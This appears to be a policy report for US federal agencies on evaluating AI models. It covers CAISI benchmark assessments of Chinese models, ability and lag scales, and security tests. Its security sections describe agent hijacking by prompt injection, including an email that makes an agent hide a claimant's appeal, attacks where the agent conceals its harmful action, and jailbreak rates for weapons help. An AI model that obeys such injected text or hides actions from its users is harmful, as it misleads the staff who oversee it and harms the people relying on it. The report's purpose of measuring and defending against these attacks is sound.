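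In spring 2026, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro did much worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are not public, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

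The table gives most of the scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment, in percent. The ± figures appear to be standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
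| PortBench: rewrite a tool in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real software bugs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
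| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group, did better than Opus 4.8 on all of these. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and 80.1% on PortBench.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built.

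### Cost, security and censorship

Only the two DeepSeek assessments compare costs, with opposite results. In 2025, one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 on 13 benchmarks at an average cost 35% lower. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven.

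CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after the agency removed those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both solved. This is a sensible way to compare them on the same work, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The price filter could also exclude a model whose tokens are expensive but which needs very few of them.

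The first three DeepSeek models CAISI tested did badly on security. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

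GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked in the test scenarios. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

The model's safeguards against misuse were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit and didn't state a harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy it is to misuse.

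The censorship test measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The 2025 DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the question set before testing Kimi, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek scores. The V4 and GLM-5.2 reports include no censorship results, and the V4 report has no security tests either.

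### One ability scale for many benchmarks

With nine benchmarks, it is often unclear which model is better overall. For the 2026 reports CAISI put the models on a single scale using item response theory (IRT), a method from human exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In a common form of IRT, the chance that a model solves a task is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

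Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI uses the simplest version, with a = 1 for every task, because it predicts results well. This version relates ability to difficulty in the same way as the simple model in NIST's AI 800-3.

On a task with difficulty b = 2, a model with ability θ = 1 has a 1/(1 + e), or 27%, chance of success, and a model with θ = 3 has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, chance. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise from 0.37 to 2.72, a factor of about 7.4. On an easier or harder task, the percentages would be different but the factor would be the same. CAISI can therefore describe the difference between two models with one number.

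As in AI 800-3, CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. For V4, it used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI can leave out some tasks for a model because the results on the others still give a rough estimate of its ability. It estimated V4's 32% on the hacking puzzles the same way, from a subset of them.

CAISI then rescales θ so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, which makes one unit of θ about 174 points. The scores were 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro, 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

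That sounds like a bigger gap than the one in the benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking puzzles and V4 an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving one were only five times V4's. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Two models of very different ability get nearly the same results on tasks that are trivial or nearly impossible for both, which brings their average scores closer together.

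The single scale also hides real differences between models, because one value of θ per model can't represent a change in their ranking from one benchmark to another. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points at fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified but lost by 17 points at rewriting tools in PortBench. Both gaps are more than twice their standard errors, even without pairing the tasks.

### From the scale to a lag in months

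CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It takes the American models that were the best from their country when they came out and fits a straight line through them. The lag is then the horizontal distance on the chart, from the Chinese model back to the time when American models had the same ability:

lag = (U − C)/s

U is the height of the American line on the day the Chinese model came out, C is the Chinese model's score, and s is the line's slope in points per month. Suppose the line stood at 1,160 points when V4 came out and was rising by 45 points a month. V4 scored 800, so the lag would be 360/45, or 8 months, which is CAISI's estimate for V4. If the line were rising by 60 points a month, the same gap would be a lag of only 6 months. So faster American progress can make the lag in months look shorter even if the Chinese models are just as far behind in ability.

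In this example, the 28-point uncertainty in V4's score changes the lag by only about 0.6 months either way. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. On a separate scale for hacking alone, CAISI matched it with Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks, but its other comparison was with Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which would make the lag about seven months.

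The published scores are weak evidence that the overall gap shrank from eight months to six between V4 and GLM-5.2. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking, the two Chinese models are within about 2 points of each other, and V4 is ahead on two of them. CAISI also changed the scale. The V4 scale gave equal weight to five domains, including abstract reasoning, where V4 did badly on ARC-AGI-2. The GLM-5.2 scale doesn't include ARC-AGI-2, so some of the apparent catching up may come from dropping a test on which Chinese models were weak.

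Other testers' results also differ. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro only three points below the best American model on its own index, according to 박 (2026), *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. Points on that index don't convert into CAISI's points or into months.

### Objections to the assessments

CAISI's choice of which models to compare, and how to set them up, affects what its reports seem to show. The 2025 headline finding that DeepSeek cost more than comparable American models depended on a comparison with one American model. In the safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, but tested the Chinese models without added filters. CAISI's reason is that someone who downloads an open-weight model would get it that way. This comparison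 is reasonable for someone deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on their own servers, but it doesn't show which company trained the safer model.

The shorter *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name them. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the American models reached step 28.5. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and the American models averaged 76.2%.

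Readers can't connect these figures to the GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI had published six days earlier. The best American score in that report was 57.2%, so the unnamed models were either much stronger or tested differently. GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark was 21.4% in the GLM-5.2 report and 24% in the later one, which doesn't explain the change. Kimi K3's place on the ability scale came from ExploitBench alone, which the two institutes acknowledged made the estimate less certain.

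Private tests also make CAISI's work harder to check. PortBench shows one of the largest gaps in both 2026 reports, and outsiders can't see its tasks. The hijacking and safeguard tests are private too. CAISI has a good reason for keeping tests private, which is to avoid contamination. It also says it committed to its overall benchmark suite before seeing V4's results, which makes it less likely that it picked tests on which V4 would do badly. Publishing a few retired tasks would let outsiders judge the quality of the tests without compromising the rest. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but the July report had only a short one.

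CAISI's assessments have also paid attention to Chinese models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek assessment, he presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". More generally, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 newsletter article, argued that standard tests should come from the market, because required government tests could help companies thwart open-source competitors.

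CAISI doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly, but its instructions explain much of its choice. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and its official tasks include assessing adversaries' systems. There is also demand for the information, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track.

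The findings look less slanted than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, neither of which supports the claim that Chinese models are bad value or unsafe. The larger problem with the focus on China is that buyers get no equally detailed reports on the weaknesses of American models.

### What an agency could use

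For an agency on USAi, the most useful findings are the American models' scores in the comparison columns. An office that wants to move old software to a newer programming language could try GPT-5.5 first, because it leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench. An office that mainly fixes bugs in existing programs has some reason to start with Opus 4.8. The mathematics scores don't help either office choose, because nearly every model in the 2026 reports scored above 90%.

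These are only starting points, however. CAISI ran the capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report with the American models' outer safeguards switched off, so agency staff would get a somewhat different product than the one tested. In the V4 report, it ran the models at high reasoning settings, which cost more. The reports also go out of date quickly. CAISI (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment a month after the model came out, and Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, four weeks later. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 was about its hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

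The reports also contain methods that an agency could copy for its own comparison. It could reproduce one of the developer's scores before trusting its setup, as CAISI did, and compare models by what they cost per finished task instead of per token. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini show why the type of work matters:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, not cached | $1.74 | $0.75 |
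| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Summarizing a 20,000-token file in 1,000 tokens would cost about 3.8 cents with V4 and 2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A task with a 1,000-token question and 20,000 tokens of output, such as one that requires a lot of reasoning, would cost 7.1 cents with V4 and 9.1 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Even if both models used the same number of tokens, an agency that mostly summarizes documents could therefore find GPT-5.4 mini cheaper, the opposite of the result on CAISI's benchmarks.

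The lag in months is relevant to international competition but doesn't help anyone choose between two American models. The results on exploit building and sensitive biology mostly don't help with that choice either, since they concern what a malicious user could get from a model. The hijacking results are more relevant, but CAISI's figures are for agents in its simulated workspace, so an agency would need to test the agent it plans to use.

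The tests of Chinese models could also matter to an agency because a contractor might build a product on a downloaded Chinese model without making this obvious to the buyer. An agency should ask which model a product uses. If it is GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2 Thinking, the agency can use CAISI's assessment as a list of things to test. For Kimi, these would include politically sensitive questions in Chinese as well as English if the office serves people who write in Chinese.

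## Tests of security and harmful output

CAISI's model assessments list hijacking results as percentages, alongside the scores for coding and mathematics. An office can use a 2% error rate on ordinary forms to estimate how many errors to expect, but it can't use a 2% attack success rate the same way, because an attacker can try again, reword the attack and concentrate on the task the model handles worst. The attacker may also need only one success. An average score is therefore weak evidence about security, even if the test is sound.

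### An agent that reads the mail

Suppose a benefits office has an AI agent that reads incoming email, sorts it by urgency and writes a summary for staff each morning. Anyone can write to the office. A message arrives that looks like an advertisement but also contains instructions for the agent to mark a claimant's appeal as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent follows them, the office misses the appeal, and the summary looks normal to staff.

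This attack is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally receive the developer's instructions and the data for a task as a single input, with no clear separation between the text they should obey and the text they should only read. The attacker in the example needs only the office's email address, not a password or a flaw in the email server.

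The possible harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes summaries can mislead staff, while one that can also open case files and send email could leak the files.

### The January 2025 hijacking study

For its study published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material the agent has to read contains a malicious one. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

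The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and UK AISI red-teamers then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agency runs.

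Both tests used the same model, so the rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from the attackers' effort. An office that saw only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and these rates don't apply to current models. But the difference between them is a good reason to ask whether the testers behind any low hijacking rate wrote attacks for that model or reused old ones. The same question applies to the red-teaming that GSA does before it admits a model to USAi. Reused tests are a problem for developers too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI had trained a model to act as an automated attacker and find new weaknesses.

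CAISI also looked more closely at five of the malicious tasks, on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most serious was sending the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. That attack rarely worked, but a single success would do far more damage than many harmless emails. Running a malicious program was both dangerous and often successful. An agency would do better to look at the rate for each task than to rely on the average.

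### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows for three success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
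| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 12% | 39% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 89% | More than 99% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time in a given situation while others almost never did, so repeating the latter achieved little.

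The same thing can happen with a 2% average. Perhaps one attack in ten works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. Someone who picks an attack at random and tries it 25 times then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 40% if every attack worked 2% of the time. But an attacker who can see which attacks work will use only the effective one, and has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

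Staff can also notice a run of odd emails from one address and block it, although in the inbox example they might not notice anything. The 40% figure is therefore a rough guide, and the rate for a particular office could be much higher or lower.

Dependence also makes a large number of successful attacks hard to interpret. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection may be the same attack repeated many times. He reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, so a developer can't assume that a larger collection will produce a safer agent.

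### A competition with 464 attackers

CAISI's later work on hijacking involved a much larger group of attackers. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, and CAISI helped design the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

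The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, which closely resembled the benefits office's problem, attackers tried to make an email agent hide an urgent contract deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

This definition makes the success rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those also passed the check on its reply. The official rate therefore leaves out some harm, such as when an agent leaks an office's file and then mentions doing so.

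The table compares the models with the lowest and highest success rates. For the last row, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and tried all of them on each model.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of the selected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

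(The results leave out four scenarios from an opening round.)

Claude did far better on every measure, but "0.5%" and "13 of 37 scenarios" give quite different impressions of the same model. The second figure is probably more relevant to an agency, since a determined attacker will try more than once.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the researchers, which could raise doubts about the ranking. But participants saw the models under random names, so they could not easily favor one company.

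General ability predicted security poorly. Across the models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. An agency therefore can't assume that the model with the best benchmark scores is also hard to hijack.

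Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights this pattern. CAISI received the full data and plans to use it to improve its own tests. The data could also help USAi, because attacks that beat a strong model make a harder test for other models than a random collection of attacks would.

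Old attacks can make newer models look safer than they are. Of the selected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that difference is probably real progress, but none of the attacks were written for Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% figure has the same weakness as the 11% in CAISI's first study.

The competition's rates also don't predict how often agencies will face successful attacks. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, information that an outsider writing to a federal office would usually lack, but they couldn't adapt over a longer exchange with the agent. The organizers also turned off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the 13 models. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist the selected attacks, 30% of which succeeded with it and 35% without it.

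The 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that used tools probably understates the statistical error. It appears to treat each attempt as independent, but participants often reused their own ideas, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A different few hundred people could easily have produced a rate outside that interval.

### Results for current models

An earlier competition in 2025 was larger, with 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks in a benchmark built from the results succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents tested, another example of how much better attackers do once they know what works.

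Gray Swan relaunched its competitions in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In a challenge that ended on November 27, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*). This range is similar to the one in the competition CAISI analyzed, but security may still have improved, because the tasks were different and the attackers may have improved too.

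Gray Swan also tests whether users can get past a model's refusals and obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. In these tests, the attacker is the user rather than a stranger who writes to the user's agent. For chemical weapons, 1.4% of attempts broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% broke those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts would be about 30% for Astra and 77% for Neon.

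Another way to measure security is by how much an attack costs. The research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Cost accounts for repeated attempts better than the success rate of a single attempt does, since a 1% success rate offers little protection if a hundred attempts cost a few dollars.

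For most offices, hijacking is probably a bigger concern than this kind of misuse. Their users are employees with accounts, and few of them are likely to want help building a weapon, but anyone can send the office an email containing instructions meant to hijack the model. Misuse matters more if the agency offers a chatbot to the public or if its staff work with dangerous materials.

### DualChem

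DualChem, the benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, covers such materials. Its 600 questions are dual-use, meaning the answers could help either legitimate research or someone trying to do harm. Chemistry experts wrote them, and reviewers with PhDs checked them. CAISI and other government specialists advised on the scope and question categories. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and Scale keeps the questions private to avoid contamination.

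Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a single model's score is about 2 percentage points, so the best models were clearly ahead of a typical one.

A higher DualChem score means that a model can give more help, but it doesn't show that the model is safer. That help could be useful to a federal crime laboratory but worrying in a public chatbot. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. DualChem's accuracy score supports claims about how well models answer written chemistry questions, but claims about safeguards need evidence on when the models refuse.

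In Scale's tests, models often flagged a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway, Sehwag reports. This is not necessarily a failure, since a legitimate chemist could have asked any of the questions, and a model that refused them all would be useless to a government laboratory. It is more worrying that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag also told FedScoop that the team had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

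Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. This large improvement only brought them to about the average score of the models alone. The higher score also doesn't show that they could do the work in a laboratory. In a 2025 laboratory trial in biology, AI did not give novices a clear advantage. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave better advice. The trial's result may therefore be out of date, and there is no comparable laboratory result for DualChem.

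Scale builds testing systems for governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding that existing safeguards and tests fall short. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that "we could easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. The government helped design the benchmark, which gives some protection against a slanted test, but outsiders can't check the private questions. Independent results would make the findings more convincing.

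### What a clean test leaves open

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none. If n independent attempts all fail, a 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so 300 failures are still compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. All attempts failed in 24 of the scenarios. By the same formula, a scenario in which all 320 attempts failed could still have a success rate of up to about 0.9%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones people tried. Successes against all the models continued at a fairly steady rate until the end, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

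Known weaknesses can be hard to rule out as well. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many of them failed. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. An agency that checks a vendor's fix by trying the old attack once or twice could easily conclude that the problem is gone when it isn't.

### How a cloud security authorization differs

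Federal agencies already have a security check for cloud services, called FedRAMP authorization, which xAI was late in seeking for Grok. It mainly covers how a company runs and protects its service. Assessors, who have traditionally used a NIST catalog of security controls, check who can log in, whether the service encrypts data, how quickly the company fixes known flaws, and how it records and reports incidents. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an authority to operate.

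None of this shows how a model will respond to a misleading email. In the benefits office, the hijacked agent marks a message as read using its own account, which has permission to do so, over an encrypted connection. The service could meet every requirement for logins and encryption, and the office could still miss the appeal. Conversely, a model that resists every known hijacking attack could run on a badly protected server from which someone steals the case files.

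The two kinds of security overlap in the permissions an agency gives its agent. Dziemian and colleagues argue that designers should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted material from controlling their actions, because training models to resist attacks is not enough. The benefits office could let its agent suggest which messages are urgent but not mark them as read, and staff could check the full list of unread mail. The agent would save less time, but a hijacked summary would be less likely to make a claimant miss an appeal. The office should run its hijacking tests with the permissions the agent will actually have, because a score for the model alone doesn't reflect them.

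## Trials with federal staff and measurement after deployment

A benchmark tests a model by itself, but in an office an employee decides when to use the model, writes the request, checks the answer and fixes the mistakes. A model that writes decent summaries can still slow an office down if checking them takes longer than writing them. It can also do more harm than expected from its error rate if staff stop looking for errors. Hands-on testing in real workflows, which GSA and NIST both promised in March, measures the employee and the model together.

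NIST promised tools for measuring performance after deployment and said they should let agencies measure it "in line with their distinct missions and operations". These tools would cover what a short trial can't, such as rare failures, unfamiliar documents and models that the vendor replaces. No trial of USAi with federal staff seems to have been published yet, so most of the useful evidence comes from other governments.

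### Designing a workflow trial

Suppose the grants office from the benchmark example wants to know whether a model helps program officers summarize applications for a review panel. The office first defines success, such as saving 5 minutes per summary with no loss of quality. It then randomly selects closed applications, and 32 officers summarize four each, two with the model and two without. The office also randomizes which applications are summarized with the model and the order in which officers work through them.

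If the officers chose which applications to use the model on, they would probably choose the ones it handles well. The comparison would then partly measure the difference between easy and hard applications. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, an Australian trial registered in 2024, has nearly the same design. Each public servant does four tasks, two of them with AI, and public servants from outside the trial grade the results.

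The office could instead give the model to half the officers and compare the two groups. This is better for studying effects over several months, or if officers might copy the model's approach when working without it. But it takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of d minutes at the 95% level, the office needs roughly:

- 7.8 × (s₁/d)² officers if everyone works both ways, where s₁ is the standard deviation of the time saved from one officer to the next
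- 15.7 × (s₂/d)² officers in each group if the groups are separate, where s₂ is the standard deviation of officers' average times

The 7.8 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for the 95% level and the 80% chance. Comparing two groups doubles this figure. If s₁ is 10 minutes, s₂ is 15 and d is 5, the first design needs about 32 officers and the second about 280. Like pairing benchmark tasks, the first design cancels out a shared source of variation, in this case each officer's natural speed.

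Timing should run from opening the application to submitting the summary, so that it includes checking and corrections. Two graders then score each summary without knowing how the officer produced it. They should count serious errors, such as a wrong dollar amount, separately from general quality, because a well-written summary can get a good average score despite containing one. If an officer has the model but ignores it, the result still counts as work done with the model, because dropping those cases would leave only results from officers who chose to use it.

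A trial of this size measures speed and typical quality fairly well but rare errors poorly. It produces only 64 summaries with the model, and even if none had a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 3/64, or about 5%.

### A randomized trial at a central bank

The Central Bank of Ireland ran one of the best public-sector trials so far. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce. Participants chose either to answer questions about an insurer's long financial report or to analyze a large insurance dataset. Everyone took a baseline test without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned some participants a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The graders did not know who had used it.

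The tool helped with documents. Staff who had it scored 2.21 on average, 17% higher than the 1.89 average for those without it, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. It made work with data worse. Staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those without it, and there was no significant difference in time. The comparison group had a spreadsheet with pivot tables, a conventional tool well suited to this kind of question.

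The AI group's results on documents also varied by question, which the average doesn't show. The group did well when the answer was in one part of the report and poorly when staff had to collect information from all over it. A benchmark made up mostly of the first kind of question would have given too favorable a result.

The 17% gain is somewhat uncertain. It fell to about 12%, or from 0.32 points to 0.23, when the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and participants' backgrounds. They also reported that weaker performers gained the most, with the average score in the lower half rising from 1.38 on the baseline test to 2.12 with AI. Some of that rise is probably regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without AI.

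Participants also timed themselves, and GPT-4o is far behind current models, so a modern model might well reverse the result for data analysis. The trial is still good evidence that the same tool can help with one task and hurt with another in the same institution. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food assistance, cites another randomized trial, in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

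### The UK's Copilot trials

The UK government has run much larger trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 licenses in twelve organizations from October to December 2024. Users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which the UK government publicized as nearly two weeks per person per year.

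The 26-minute figure came from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range, from less than 5 minutes a day to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Nobody measured the work itself, and the trial had no comparison group.

The people who answered also seem to have used Copilot more than those who didn't. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while usage records suggest that about a fifth of license holders were inactive in a typical month. If those who didn't answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average for everyone would be about 18 minutes.

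The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organizations, also ran its own evaluation, published as *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licenses to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For a week, users kept diaries in which they recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department analyzed 300 of these diaries.

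It then corrected the estimates by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if nobody used Copilot's output or if the user did the task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. The correction is useful but a little harsh, since a meeting summary that nobody would have written before may still be worth having.

The department also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

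| Task | Saving per task in diaries | Observed time, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing | 0.8 hours (research) | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |
| Data analysis | 0.6 hours | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |

For data analysis, the diaries and the observations gave opposite results. Users thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour per task, but the people observed using it were slower and less accurate. For presentations, Copilot users saved almost 8 minutes but produced much worse slides, a result that would have looked like a success if only time had been measured.

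Only eleven people took part, so one unusually skilled participant could have changed any of these averages. The scoring may not have been fully blind, because some Copilot users added the department's disclaimer about AI to their work. The department used the observations only to supplement its other findings.

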